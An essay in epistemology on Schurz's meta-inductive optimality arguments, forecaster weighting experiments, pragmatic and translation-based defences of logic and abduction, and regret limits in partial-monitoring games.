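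Schurz wants to support exchangeability as the basic generalisation. Probabilities are exchangeable if they depend on how often each outcome has occurred and not on the order or the dates. For example, after two wet days and one dry one, the probability of rain is the same for every later day, whichever of the three days was dry. Schurz argues that a person is justified in believing in exchangeability if her meta-inductive probabilities turn out approximately exchangeable in many games, with different sequences and with predictions that look different distances ahead.

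The pool must also contain suitable methods. Suppose the chance of rain is 0.6 every day. One method always forecasts 0.8, and another forecasts 0.7 on even days and 0.5 on odd days. Under square loss, the first loses 0.04 a day more than a forecaster who knows the true chance, and the second loses only 0.01 more. So the meta-inductivist comes to favour the second, and her forecasts go up and down although the chance of rain never changes. Schurz therefore requires the pool to contain a basic inductive rule such as the straight rule, whose expected extra loss falls to 0.0024 a day after 100 days and keeps shrinking. But the straight rule can take a long time to gain most of the weight. With exponential weights and these three methods, it takes about 10,000 days to reach eighteen times the weight of the alternating method.

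These tests don't solve Goodman's riddle. Schurz expects that methods designed to deviate on particular sequences will become too complicated to keep in the pool as people test more sequences. But all the tests use past events, for which Switch makes the same predictions as induction. Its rule includes only one date, so further testing doesn't make it more complicated. Schurz's support for generalisations therefore also depends on having a reason to exclude Switch from the pool.

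The support reaches only as far as people can test. Schurz calls a generalisation weak if it covers only that range. Biologists who say that all ravens are black may mean the next 1,000 or 10,000 years, since a mutation could change the colour. A strong generalisation, such as the claim that salt dissolves in water, is meant to hold for ever. People can't use existing records to choose between the weak and strong versions of a claim, because both fit them equally well. The strong version is simpler, which makes it more convenient but not more likely to be true. To argue that it is true, scientists have to explain the records by a law of nature, and Schurz accepts that this step needs a separate defence.

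Schurz also applies meta-induction to the success rates of methods. A person can treat "the meteorologist is right" as an event, collect predictions of how often it will happen, and weight each prediction by its source's past success. If the meteorologist's success rate is stable enough, this gives an estimate of his reliability. Schurz sees no conflict with Hume, because the estimate rests on experience and only the optimality of meta-induction has to be proved in advance. A gambler who did this for a group of bad tipsters would learn which of them is best, and also that even the best one's tips justify only small bets.

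## How track-record weighting performs in tests

Under Schurz's theorem, the meta-inductivist can be up to 8.3 points behind the best of three methods after 20 rounds, but she is usually much closer. Suppose the methods are Majority, which predicts whichever weather has been more common so far, Minority, which predicts the opposite, and Half, which always predicts 0.5. Majority and Minority also predict 0.5 when wet and dry days are tied. If it rains on all 20 days, Majority scores 19.5 points under absolute loss. The meta-inductivist scores 18.4 with exponential weights, and most of the 1.1-point gap arises in the first five days.

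A simulation with the same pool covers all 1,048,576 possible sequences of 20 wet and dry days, including harder cases than steady rain. In the most regular sequences, copying the leader and regret-based weights both beat exponential weights because they stop relying on Half sooner. In irregular sequences, exponential weights are the best of the three at avoiding scores well below 10. Square loss punishes large errors more heavily, which favours this more cautious method. Under square loss, exponential weights have a higher average score over all the sequences than everything except Half. If every number of wet days from 0 to 20 is equally likely, which makes regular sequences much more common, they have the highest average of all.

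Learning from track records can lower scores only slightly even when there is nothing to learn. In another simulation, each event had a value of 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9, and the pool contained four simple methods. Over all possible sequences of 20 events, always predicting 0.5 had the highest average score under square loss, at 17.87 points. Exponential weights averaged 17.78, regret-based weights 17.55 and copying the leader 17.50.

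### Guessing from clues

Real forecasting problems are less regular than constant rain but more regular than the average sequence. In *Attractivity Weighting*, Thorn and Schurz tested regret-based weights on 20 real data sets, with subjects ranging from house prices to how long mammals sleep. In each round, the task was to say which of two objects ranked higher, such as which of two German cities had more inhabitants.

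Each method in the pool was a single clue, such as one that favours a city with a university over a city without one. If both cities have a university, or neither does, the clue makes no prediction and scores half a point. The strategies could also use the opposite of any clue, in case it pointed the wrong way. Thorn and Schurz ran 1,000 games for each data set, each with the pairs in a different random order.

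The main rival was take-the-best, which follows the clue with the best record among those that make a prediction in that round. The table shows how often the other strategies made the same prediction as take-the-best.

| Strategy | Agreement with take-the-best |
|---|---|
| Regret-based weights | 98% |
| Success rates as weights | 93% |
| Regression | 85% |
| Equal weights | 83% |
| Following clues in random order | 83% |

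Take-the-best usually scored slightly higher than regret-based weights, but in only four of the 20 data sets did its lead ever exceed 0.01 per round. With eight clues and their opposites, the theorem would allow regret-based weights to fall 0.4 behind the best clue after 100 rounds. The two strategies are so similar because a clue gets regret-based weight only if its record is better than the meta-inductivist's own. When one clue is clearly the best, it soon has all the weight.

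Using success rates as weights did about as well as either of them, although Schurz's long-run theorems count against it. Regression was generally the best way of combining the clues, but it had an advantage because it learned from the actual populations of the cities already seen, while the other strategies learned only which city in each pair was larger. The equal-weights strategy also made some use of the record, since it left out any clue that had been wrong more often than right.

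These results suggest that copying works well if one clue is more informative than all the weaker ones together, but that combining all the clues works better if several weaker ones can jointly outweigh the best. Thorn and Schurz report earlier simulations in which success-rate weights beat regret-based weights for this reason. To remedy this, they added regression, equal weights and success-rate weights to the meta-inductivist's pool of methods. On average, she then stayed close to the best strategy from the early rounds onwards.

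The ranking of strategies also depended on how loss was measured. Another test used the same 20 data sets, with 100 games of 100 rounds for each. Under absolute loss, copying the leader usually did best, followed by regret-based weights and then exponential weights. Under square loss, the order was reversed, with exponential weights beating the other two strategies in all 20 data sets and the best single clue in 15 of them.

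In all these data sets, following a clue did not affect how good it was. Thorn and Schurz point out that this is not always so. If everyone in a fishing village goes to the spot with the best past catches, they will crowd each other out and all catch less. They would do better to treat the weights as probabilities and spread out over several spots. The same applies to drivers choosing a route or firms deciding which market to enter.

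### Eight seasons of football

Unlike clues, people can get better or worse at predicting. Monash University runs a competition in which people give probabilities for the results of Australian football matches. The records for 2005 to 2012 cover 1,514 matches and 1,072 players, most of whom made few predictions. The pool in one test was the 31 players who had predicted at least three quarters of the matches.

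| Forecaster | Success rate under absolute loss |
|---|---|
| Best player | 0.617 |
| Copying the leader | 0.613 |
| Regret-based weights | 0.610 |
| Exponential weights | 0.606 |

The leading player changed often, which in theory is dangerous for a strategy that copies the leader but did little harm here. Copying the leader was the worst of the three strategies for about the first 100 matches, a little over half a season, and was slightly ahead after that. Exponential weights finished 0.011 per match behind the best player, or about 17 points over eight seasons. The theorem's upper bound was about 0.08 per match. Under square loss, all three strategies came closer to the best player, and exponential weights did best.

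Nobody could have chosen this pool in 2005, because membership depended on who would still be playing years later. If the players who stayed were better than those who left, the success rates are higher than a meta-inductivist could have expected at the time. This selection effect matters less for comparing the strategies, since all three used the same pool.

The test also left out a plain average of the 31 predictions. Under absolute loss, this average would have scored exactly as well as the average player in matches that had a winner. Under square loss, it would have scored better than the average player.

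The competition has its own computer player, which blends the other players' predictions using weights based on their scores so far that season. The university calls this access to other people's predictions slightly "cheating", but Schurz's meta-inductivist needs the same access. Because the program uses only the current season's scores, it can respond quickly when a player gets better or worse, but it has only one season's matches to learn from, an average of about 190 in the 2005 to 2012 records.

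### Why a plain average is hard to beat

Suppose two forecasters predict tomorrow's temperature, and their errors are independent and average out to zero. The first forecaster's average squared error is 1, and the second's is 1.5. The plain average of their forecasts then has an average squared error of (1 + 1.5)/4, or 0.625. Including the worse forecaster therefore reduces the error by more than a third compared with using the better one alone.

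The ideal weights, 0.6 and 0.4, are inversely proportional to the forecasters' average squared errors. They reduce the error only a little further, to 0.6. But nobody knows the ideal weights in advance, and estimates from a short record may be badly wrong. After ten days, the second forecaster could easily be ahead by luck.

The table shows how long the record must be before the estimated weights do better than a plain average, assuming the errors follow a bell curve.

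| Second forecaster's error | Error of plain average | Error with ideal weights | Days needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.750 | 0.667 | About 7 |
| 1.5 | 0.625 | 0.600 | About 22 |
| 1.1 | 0.525 | 0.524 | About 440 |

Track-record weighting requires the longest record when the forecasters are almost equally good, which is also when the right weights make the least difference. So a person with a short record loses little by using equal weights. With more forecasters, she has more weights to estimate from the same number of days.

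Schurz's strategy also has a difficulty here, because if the first forecaster stays ahead, exponential weights eventually move almost entirely to him and the meta-inductivist's error rises to 1. A plain average would do better in every row of the table. This is consistent with the theorem, which compares her only with the methods in her pool. She should therefore add the plain average to the pool as a separate method, much as Thorn and Schurz did with equal weights in their tests. Going from two methods to three raises the permitted shortfall by about a quarter, but an extra method raises it much less in a larger pool.

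Averaging helps much less if the forecasters make the same mistakes. If the second forecaster copied the first, the average would be no better than the first alone. Thorn and Schurz (2012), in *Meta-Induction and the Wisdom of Crowds*, considered whether meta-induction might make groups less accurate in this way, since groups seem to judge best when their members think independently. The problem arises when the forecasters themselves start following whoever has the best record, because the pool then contains fewer independent opinions than it seems to. One person who privately averages other people's forecasts doesn't reduce their independence.

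### How many scored cases are needed

With yes-or-no questions, the number of questions it takes for the better method to pull ahead depends mainly on how much the methods differ in accuracy. Suppose one method is right 80 per cent of the time and another 60 per cent, and their mistakes are independent. After about 30 questions, the better method has a 95 per cent chance of being ahead. Reaching the same chance takes about 500 questions if the methods are right 70 and 65 per cent of the time, and nearly 12,000 if they are right 70 and 69 per cent of the time.

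Methods that usually agree can be easier to compare. If the methods with success rates of 70 and 65 per cent disagree on only one question in ten, the better one must be right in three quarters of those disagreements. About 125 questions are then enough to tell the two apart, although only the dozen or so on which they disagree provide evidence.

The meta-inductivist can use a track record before she is nearly certain which method is better. If she has to choose between these two methods and their success rates are stable, the one that is ahead is always more likely to be the better one. When their mistakes are independent, copying the leader after ten questions gives her an expected success rate of 68.0 per cent, only slightly above the 67.5 per cent she would get by picking one at random.

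Someone with three or more methods can also take a majority vote. Suppose a developer puts yes-or-no questions to three language models that are right 80, 70 and 70 per cent of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 83 per cent of the time, which is better than the best model alone. But models trained on much the same text may share many mistakes. If the two weaker models always gave the same answer, they would outvote the best one whenever it disagreed, and the majority would be right only 70 per cent of the time.

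The developer can find out which case is closer to the truth by adding the majority vote to the pool and scoring it like any other method. If the mistakes are independent, the developer will need about 700 questions with known answers to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing the majority vote score higher than the best model.

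## Pragmatic defences of methods that make no predictions

Some of the methods people rely on most never produce answers that anyone could score against known answers, as developers do with language models. Rules of logic make no predictions. A physicist who explains falling apples by a gravitational force can check where the apples land, but she never observes the force. A man who decides that it would be wrong to break a promise does not later observe whether he was right.

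A method can sometimes be vindicated without a track record. Suppose a woman believes to degree 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and to the same degree that it won't. Her two square losses will total 0.52 whether or not it rains. Lowering both degrees of belief to 0.5 would reduce the total to 0.50 in either case, so she can see today that she ought to change her mind. James M. Joyce argued that anyone whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability can improve on them in this way. Pettigrew (2024), in *Gerhard Schurz's Optimality Justifications*, compares Schurz's arguments to Joyce's because in both a person can recognise the better option without knowing how things will turn out.

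But Joyce assumes that it will either rain or not, and that it can't do both. These are principles of classical logic, and checking every case is a poor way to defend logic itself. Schurz shows this with an invented rule, modus nonsense, which leads from "if P then Q" and "P" to "not Q". Suppose both premises are true. By the usual definition of "if", Q is true if P is, and P is true. So, by modus nonsense, Q is not true, and the rule has apparently led from truths to a truth. The usual check on modus ponens has the same form, so someone who doubted modus ponens would need some other reason to prefer it.

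### Projects that nobody may give up

Enoch and Schechter (2008), in *How Are Basic Belief-Forming Methods Justified?*, look for that reason in what people need the rule for. They focus on basic methods, which support a person's other methods but get no support from them. Their examples include modus ponens, perception, memory, moral intuition and inference to the best explanation (abduction), which accepts a hypothesis because it explains the evidence better than its rivals. People could have had other basic methods, such as wishful thinking or "inference to the third worst explanation". Enoch and Schechter find it hard to believe that there is no reason why some basic methods are justified and others are not.

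Their account starts from projects that a person rationally ought to pursue. One is the explanatory project of making sense of the world, in the everyday way that someone does when she wonders why the lights have gone out. Another is the deliberative project of deciding what to do. A person who lacks the means to an ordinary end can give up the end, but Enoch and Schechter think that someone who stopped explaining or deliberating would be less than fully rational. They argue as follows:

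1. A thinker rationally ought to engage in a certain project.
2. She can succeed in it by using a certain method.
3. She cannot succeed in it if that method is ineffective.
4. So, unless she has reasons against the method, she is justified in using it as a basic method, even if she has no prior reason to think it reliable.

Enoch and Schechter call a method effective for a thinker if she can succeed with it. The third premise therefore allows that other methods might work too, and rules out only that another method would work where this one failed. Reichenbach made the same claim for induction, but he needed it to hold in every possible world, whereas Enoch and Schechter consider only possibilities close enough to bear on what people like us can do. There may be a remote world where mystical contemplation instantly makes everything clear, but that doesn't count against inference to the best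 explanation here.

Modus ponens passes their test because people have to plan. Suppose a woman plans to take the bus if it rains, and it rains. To carry out the plan, she has to infer by modus ponens that it is time to take the bus. No required project seems to depend on affirming the consequent, the fallacy of inferring "it is raining" from "if it rains, the street is wet" and "the street is wet".

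The case for moral intuition is similar but more controversial. A man who has promised to help a friend move house gets an offer of a day's paid work, and he weighs the promise against the money. Enoch and Schechter think his weighing would have little value if his sense of what matters had no connection with what really matters, so his deliberation can succeed only if his intuitions are at least roughly reliable. They conclude that he is justified in relying on at least some of them. Enoch has used a related argument to defend the existence of objective truths about what people should do. Someone who doubts that such truths exist would probably deny that deliberation needs them, and say that the man deliberates well if he acts on what he cares about after thinking it over.

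BonJour's complaint about Reichenbach applies here, since needing a method is no evidence for the beliefs it produces. Reichenbach compared the inductivist to a blind man lost in the mountains, who follows a path with his stick because he has no other hope of getting out. The blind man has no reason to believe the path leads to safety. Enoch and Schechter agree, but reply that survival is not a rationally required project, and that he can follow the path without believing it is safe. They also consider a person who is threatened with having her senses scrambled unless she adopts some foolish method. She would have a practical reason to adopt it, but she would have reasoned her way to it from the threat, so she would not be using it as a basic method and their account would not apply.

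This reply makes the account less useful for choosing a method. Someone who compares two methods and adopts one because it meets Enoch and Schechter's conditions has also reasoned her way to it, and they say that the justification for a method adopted that way has to come from more basic methods. Their account may explain why people are justified in reasoning as they already do, but it was not meant to help anyone decide how to start reasoning.

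Even as an explanation, the pragmatic defence rarely favours one sensible method over another. The critics who found infinitely many rivals to Reichenbach's straight rule can also find rivals to inference to the best explanation, such as a rule that gives slightly more weight to simplicity. If the usual rule left people unable to explain anything, the rival presumably would too, so the defence covers both. Enoch and Schechter accept this. They want to show that people are justified in using the rule they have, and they allow that a close relative may be justified too. The defence does not cover inference to the third worst explanation, because nobody could make sense of the world with it. Enoch and Schechter conjecture that no method is both close enough to ours to work and so strange that calling it justified would be absurd.

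Enoch and Schechter treat a community of counter-inductive reasoners in the same way. These people may be unable to think any other way, so they would have no hope of predicting anything if counter-induction failed. But they can't succeed with counter-induction either, so the second premise is false for them, which Enoch and Schechter call bad luck.

A harder case involves luck. A demon gives one woman false experiences that exactly match another woman's true ones. Both look for explanations with equal care, and most people would say they are equally justified, yet only one may be in a position to succeed. Enoch and Schechter admit that their account seems to treat the two women differently, but argue that every plausible account must have some result of this kind.

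### Trust and established practice

Crispin Wright, a British philosopher, modelled a different defence on Reichenbach's. *Warrant for Nothing* (2004) argues that people can have a right to trust a claim without evidence for it. One form of this right, strategic entitlement, comes from dominance reasoning. It requires that a person has no sufficient reason to think the claim false, and that trusting it is her best strategy however things turn out. Suppose a castaway finds nothing to eat except an unfamiliar berry. If it is safe, she will live by eating it, and if it is poisonous, she will die whether she eats it or starves. So she may trust that it is safe. Similarly, people who trust that nature is uniform will learn from experience if they are right, and will supposedly lose nothing if they are wrong.

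The argument inherits Reichenbach's difficulty with clairvoyants, who might do well in a disorderly world. The more basic objection is that the castaway's hunger is not evidence about the berry. Wright answers that the entitlement covers only trust, an attitude that guides inquiry but falls short of belief. This is a fair reply to the objection, but it leaves open whether people may believe what they infer from things they merely trust. A meteorologist who merely trusts that nature is uniform seems to have no better claim to believe her forecast than to believe in uniformity. The argument also wouldn't help a castaway choose between two kinds of berry, just as Reichenbach's wouldn't help his fisherman choose between nets.

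The American philosopher William Alston defended doxastic practices, his term for socially established ways of forming beliefs, such as perception and memory. Nobody can show that perception is reliable without relying on it, since even an eye test requires somebody to look at the chart. Alston thought any replacement would face the same problem and that giving up an established practice would be extremely difficult, so he concluded that keeping it is practically rational. He added that a person can't sincerely use a practice while refusing to regard it as reliable, so regarding it as reliable is practically rational too. This defence may fail if the practice keeps producing contradictions or conflicts with a more firmly established one.

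But incompatible practices can pass this test equally well. In *Perceiving God* (1991), Alston used the argument to defend beliefs that Christians form through religious experience, but other religions have equally old practices that lead to conflicting beliefs. He replied by imagining one culture whose people see separate objects, as we do, and another whose people see a single continuous medium that is denser in some places. Both groups get around without difficulty, and no neutral test favours either way of seeing. Alston thought it would be reasonable for each culture to carry on as before. He granted that religious diversity weakens the support for each practice, but thought that some support remains.

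That seems right for a person who grew up with one of the practices and would find it hard to change. But Alston's reasons depend on that history. A newcomer to both practices has neither to give up, so the argument doesn't help her choose which to learn.

### Translating one logic into another

*Optimality justifications* (2018) extends Schurz's approach from induction to logic and abduction, and Pettigrew reports that Schurz's 2024 book on the subject gives a chapter to logic and two to abduction. Schurz hopes to help people with different world views settle their disagreements by argument. He therefore insists that people be able to grasp and use a justification, whereas Enoch and Schechter's conditions can hold without anybody knowing it.

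He cannot score a logic by its predictions, so he compares logics by what people can represent with them. He argues that a person who adopts classical logic can translate what users of other logics say into her own language and reproduce their reasoning there. If another logic is useful for some purpose, she can have its benefits without giving up classical logic.

In classical logic, every statement is either true or false. In 1920 the Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz proposed a logic with a third value, undetermined, which might suit "it will rain tomorrow" if the future is open. If that sentence is undetermined, so is its negation. An "or" statement takes the higher of its two parts' values, where true is highest, undetermined is in the middle and false is lowest. So "it will rain tomorrow or it will not", which is always true in classical logic, can be undetermined in Łukasiewicz's.

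A classical logician can describe all this by adding three expressions to her language: T(S) for "S is true", U(S) for "S is undetermined" and F(S) for "S is false". Each of these is simply true or false, even when S is undetermined. She adds an axiom that exactly one of the three holds for each sentence, and then writes Łukasiewicz's rules as further axioms. For "not", they are:

- T(not S) if and only if F(S)
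- U(not S) if and only if U(S)
- F(not S) if and only if T(S)

To assert a sentence in Łukasiewicz's logic is to claim that it is true, so she translates the assertion of S as T(S). The assertion of "S or not S" becomes T(S or not S), which by her axioms amounts to "T(S) or F(S)".

| Value of S | Value of "S or not S" for Łukasiewicz | "T(S) or F(S)" in classical logic |
|---|---|---|
| True | True | True |
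| Undetermined | Undetermined | False |
| False | True | True |

The classical logician agrees that "T(S) or F(S)" is not a law, because it fails in the middle row. Łukasiewicz does accept "if S then S" as a law, because he counts an "if" statement as true whenever its second part has at least as good a value as its first. The translation of "if S then S" comes to "T(S) or U(S) or F(S)", which follows from the axiom that one of the three must hold. Schurz proves that a sentence is a law of Łukasiewicz's logic exactly when its translation follows classically from the axioms, and a corresponding result holds for arguments. The axioms don't commit the classical logician to thinking that any sentence is undetermined.

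The same approach works for several other logics if the classical logician adds suitable expressions. Intuitionists, who think that mathematical objects are mental constructions, assert a mathematical statement only if they can prove it. They do not accept as a law of logic that Goldbach's conjecture (every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes) either holds or does not. The classical logician can read them as refusing to assume that there is either a proof of the conjecture or a proof that no such proof exists, and she wouldn't assume that either. For logics that allow a statement such as "this sentence is false" to be both true and false, she adds "only true", "only false" and "both". In quantum logic, a physicist may assert that an electron is at the left or the right slit when neither "it is at the left" nor "it is at the right" holds. The classical logician can read this as the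 claim that a measurement is certain to find the electron at one slit or the other, which does not imply that there is one slit where a measurement is certain to find it.

Schurz conjectures that a translation exists for every non-classical logic. Logicians explain all the ones he knows of in classical terms, and he reasons that these explanations should already provide what a translation needs.

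Translation can also go the other way. A follower of Łukasiewicz can add "classically true" and "classically false" to his language, with axioms that make every sentence one or the other, and reproduce all of classical logic. By Schurz's standard, Łukasiewicz's logic is then optimal too. Schurz accepts this, and claims only that nobody loses by choosing classical logic. But classical logic can't be translated into Graham Priest's logic of paradox, where statements can be both true and false, because that logic has no way to express that a statement is only true. Intuitionists could add the classical expressions, but would then have to accept that every statement is provably true or provably not, which goes against the spirit of their view. Schurz thinks that classical logic also has advantages as a common language for comparing the others.

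A critic can grant every translation and reply that the dispute is about which arguments to accept, not about what people can represent. Suppose a mathematician derives a contradiction from the assumption that no number has a certain property, and concludes that some number has it. An intuitionist won't agree until somebody shows how to find one. The translation lets her report his position accurately, by saying that the number exists but that nobody has a constructive proof. They still disagree about whether the number exists. Both already knew that her argument was valid in classical logic, and he wanted to know why he should accept arguments of that kind.

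A meta-inductivist shifts her predictions towards a rival with a better record, but a classical logician who has translated her rival's reasoning has no comparable reason to shift her beliefs towards his. Schurz separates the worry that users of rival logics can't state what they disagree about from the worry that the choice between the logics is a matter of taste. He has a good answer to the first, but translation removes the second only where one logic can reproduce the other but not vice versa.

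The argument also uses classical logic to show that the translations work. This is a minor problem for Łukasiewicz's logic, since the proof is mostly a matter of checking finite tables, which an intuitionist can also do. It is more of a problem for a follower of Priest, because modus ponens is not generally valid in Priest's logic.

### Explanations that go beyond the evidence

Schurz intends his defence of abduction for the theories behind successful predictions, such as Newton's. He judges these theories by their predictive success, but also by their simplicity and unity, which make a theory easier to use. With one law of gravitation, an astronomer can handle apples, tides and planets without remembering a separate rule for each.

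If part of a person's theory is false and leads to a wrong prediction, she can notice the error and revise the theory, as astronomers eventually did when Mercury's orbit failed to match Newton's laws. If the false part never leads to a wrong prediction, it will do her no practical harm. Schurz concludes that people can only gain by adopting the simplest and most unified theory available. He expects even Bas van Fraassen, a philosopher who rejects the usual defences of inference to the best explanation, would accept this argument.

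But an engineer may not discover that her theory of metal fatigue is false until a bridge collapses. Schurz's theorem limits regret in the prediction game, but he has no similar limit for the harm a false theory can do before somebody corrects it. An engineer who relied only on tests of her materials, without a general theory, might have built a safer bridge. So "only gain" seems too strong, although it may be true in the long run.

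The argument also supports using a theory, but not believing it. To justify belief, Schurz appeals to common causes. Suppose a woman sees a cup on her desk on half of all mornings, and on half of all mornings she reaches out and feels one. If the two experiences were unrelated, they would occur together on about a quarter of mornings. In fact they occur together on half, and neither causes the other. A real cup that causes both would explain the match. Schurz likewise infers a world of solid objects from the countless correlations among people's experiences.

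This inference needs the principle that such correlations have a common cause. Schurz defends the principle by how well it unifies what people observe, which leads back to the argument from usefulness. In 2018 he left open whether a stronger defence of belief in an external world was possible without circularity. In a later paper, *Optimality justifications and the optimality principle*, he uses what he calls optimality principles to argue from a method's optimality to the acceptability of a particular belief it produces. These principles matter because Henderson objected to his defence of induction on the ground that justification does not pass so easily from one level to another.

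A more direct argument for abduction is that the success of science would be a mystery if inference to the best explanation were unreliable. This argument uses the rule it supports, since it infers the rule's reliability as the best explanation of that success. Schurz considers such arguments worthless for the reason Salmon gave against Black. Enoch and Schechter are more tolerant. They think a rule-circular argument is useless to someone who needs a reason to trust the rule before using it, but that users of a basic method need no such reason. An astrologer cannot defend astrology this way, because no required project depends on it. On their account, Black could have appealed to induction's record, but Salmon's counter-inductive reasoner could not have appealed to the record of counter-induction. This difference between the two cases is real, but it would persuade only someone who already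 agreed about which projects are required and which methods can succeed in them.

### What it would take to choose

Suppose the man who promised to help his friend goes by his intuitions about cases, and his sister always works out which action would do the most good. He thinks he should keep the promise, but she thinks he should take the paid work and give the money to charity.

Enoch and Schechter's account could help them choose only if they shared a project and agreed on what success in it would be. They both want to decide well, but he would count it as a failure if their deliberation led them to betray a friend, and she would if it left more people badly off. If success only means deciding in a way that is worth the trouble, both methods may succeed. Wright's argument would need the further premise that one method does at least as well as the other however things turn out, which again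 requires an agreed measure of doing well. On Alston's view, each of them could keep their own method, and there would be grounds to favour one only if the other kept producing contradictory results or conflicted with something better established.

Schurz would not need an agreed measure of success if one method could reproduce the other's results. The sister can learn to predict her brother's verdicts and record them as "intuition says that he should keep the promise", much as a classical logician records what an intuitionist can prove. Her brother can do the same with her calculations. Each can then represent the other's reasoning, as with classical logic and Łukasiewicz's, so the comparison favours neither method. If only the sister could represent the other's reasoning, someone who had not yet chosen a method would have a reason to start with hers, since they could still work out what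 the brother would say. They would then have to decide which of the two verdicts to act on.

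## Why philosophy does not supply the feedback that weighting needs

The brother and sister who disagree about the promise could act on the verdict of whoever has the better record, if anyone could say how often each of them has been right. Meta-induction would then tell them how to weigh the two records. But it needs several inputs:

- questions that every method answers
- answers that a person can average or choose between at random
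- a loss that everyone accepts
- outcomes that somebody reveals
- many rounds

A weather forecaster has all of these. Philosophers have some trouble with the questions, the answers and the number of rounds, but a much more serious problem is that they lack revealed outcomes and an accepted loss function.

### Questions, answers and rounds

When someone asks whether the man with the stopped clock knows the time, the naturalist and the engineer may take up different questions, which gives the meta-inductivist nothing to score. She could award half a point for not answering, as Thorn and Schurz did when a clue made no prediction. But then a method that never answered would have a success rate of 50 per cent and beat one that was right 45 per cent of the time, which is a respectable record on questions with four possible answers.

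She also has to decide what counts as one question. Forecasters can count each day as one, but philosophers have no such unit, and *Are Philosophers Absurd?* (2026) notes that they have broken the classic big questions into ever smaller and more technical ones. If they split free will into fifty questions and leave the existence of God as one, whichever method is best on free will is likely to have the best overall record.

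Averaging is easier to arrange, because philosophers can give the probability that a claim is true. If the meta-inductivist has to answer yes or no, she can choose at random, since the truth about free will, for example, presumably doesn't depend on her choice. Averaging is still difficult because philosophical answers depend on each other.

| Method | Do fish feel pain? | If they do, is angling wrong? | Is angling wrong? |
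|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |

If she sides with the majority on each question, she will accept both premises and reject the conclusion that follows from them. If she picks a method at random for each question separately, she will do the same about 30 per cent of the time. If she instead picks one method at random and adopts all three of its answers, her expected score stays the same and she contradicts herself only if the method does.

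The shortage of rounds is harder to fix. In *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?* (2014), David Chalmers says that any philosopher could easily list ten or so big questions. With three methods, Schurz's theorem permits a shortfall of up to 0.59 after ten rounds, and it takes about 1,400 rounds to bring that limit down to 0.05.

### When nobody reveals the answers

Even a long list of questions would not help if nobody revealed the answers. Suppose the pool contains two methods, one that always predicts 0 and one that always predicts 1. Every question has a correct answer, 0 or 1, but the meta-inductivist never learns it, so she could write down all her predictions, p_1 to p_n, before the first round.

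If every answer is 0, her total absolute loss is

p_1 + p_2 + … + p_n.

If every answer is 1, it is

(1 − p_1) + (1 − p_2) + … + (1 − p_n).

These totals add up to n, so at least one of them is n/2 or more. In either case, one of the two methods has lost nothing. So there is a sequence of answers on which her regret is at least n/2, or half a point per round, however long she plays.

Choosing at random doesn't help, because the same sums then give her expected loss. Square loss helps a little. Whatever she predicts, her losses in the two cases add up to at least 1/2 per round, so her regret in one of them is at least n/4, which still grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

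For comparison, when a player has two methods and sees every outcome, the lowest regret she can guarantee in a long game of known length n is about √(n/2π), according to Gravin and colleagues.

| Rounds | Regret if she sees every outcome | Regret if she sees none |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 13 | 500 |
| 1,000,000 | 400 | 500,000 |

This doesn't contradict Schurz's theorem, which assumes that she knows every method's score.

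Revealing some of the answers helps only with those questions. Suppose philosophers can check 900 answers out of 1,000, perhaps because those questions are really about logic or history, but can never check the other 100. Whatever the meta-inductivist learns from the 900, she gets no feedback on the other 100, and by the same argument she can fall 50 points behind on them. Expecting the method that did best on the 900 to do best on the rest may be reasonable, but it is an assumption about questions on which nobody has checked any method, and her theorem was supposed to make such assumptions unnecessary.

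### Games with partial feedback

People often learn something about an outcome without seeing it. Computer scientists study such cases as games, under the name partial monitoring. In each round, a learner chooses an action, such as following a certain method, and an opponent chooses an outcome. The learner then sees a signal that depends on both. She knows in advance what loss and what signal each action would produce for each outcome, but she doesn't see the outcome or her loss. Her regret is how much more she loses in total than she would have lost by always taking the best single action.

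Antos, Bartók and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Classification of Finite Partial-Monitoring Games*, give the example of an apple grower who must either sell or taste each apple. The grower loses one point for selling a rotten apple and one for tasting a healthy apple, because nobody will buy it afterwards. The grower learns whether an apple is rotten only by tasting it. In the worst case, the grower's regret grows roughly as the square root of the number of apples, the same rate as if the grower always found out whether each apple was rotten.

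A second example is a spam filter that can ask the user whether an email is spam. It loses a point each time it asks, the same as for a mistake. Getting information therefore loses more points here than in the apple example, where tasting is the right choice if the apple is rotten. Suppose the filter asks about k emails, picked at random, and so loses k points. An estimate from k answers is typically wrong by about 1/√k, so relying on it for n emails loses roughly n/√k points. The two losses are equal when k is n^(2/3). With 1,000 emails, the filter would ask about 100 and lose another 100 points or so through its mistakes.

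Bartók, Foster and colleagues (2013) prove in *Partial monitoring* that games with finitely many actions and outcomes, apart from some degenerate ones, fall into four classes. In trivial games, one action is best whatever happens, so a learner who picks it has no regret. The table shows the other three classes, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors.

| Class | Growth of regret | Regret per round after 1,000 rounds | After 1,000,000 rounds |
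|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | √n | 0.03 | 0.001 |
| Hard | n^(2/3) | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Hopeless | n | 1 | 1 |

No game has regret that grows at a rate between these classes, such as n^0.9. Lattimore and Szepesvári, in *Cleaning up the Neighborhood*, extend the classification to the degenerate games and correct errors in earlier proofs. The classes only describe how regret grows with the number of rounds. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Minimax Regret in Partial Monitoring* (2019) points out that the known limits for easy games include a constant that can be arbitrarily large, so an easy game may still take impractically long to learn. The classification also doesn't cover predictions that can be any number between 0 and 1, though the proof about hidden answers does. *Linear Partial Monitoring for Sequential Decision-Making* (2023) calls the full classification of games with continuous actions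 an open question.

A game is hopeless if the learner can't estimate, from all the signals she could get, how much better one action is than another. This can happen even when she knows which action was better in every round. Bartók and colleagues describe a game with two actions and six possible outcomes.

| Outcome | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of action A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
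| Loss of action B | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The learner can recognise the first four outcomes, but outcomes 5 and 6 give her the same signal. When she sees it, she knows that B was better, but not whether it was better by three points or by five. Suppose that in every nine rounds she sees outcome 1 four times and the ambiguous signal five times. If the signal always means outcome 5, A loses 29 points and B loses 34. If it always means outcome 6, A loses 34 and B loses 29. She sees the same signals either way, so she can't find out which action is better overall, however many rounds she plays.

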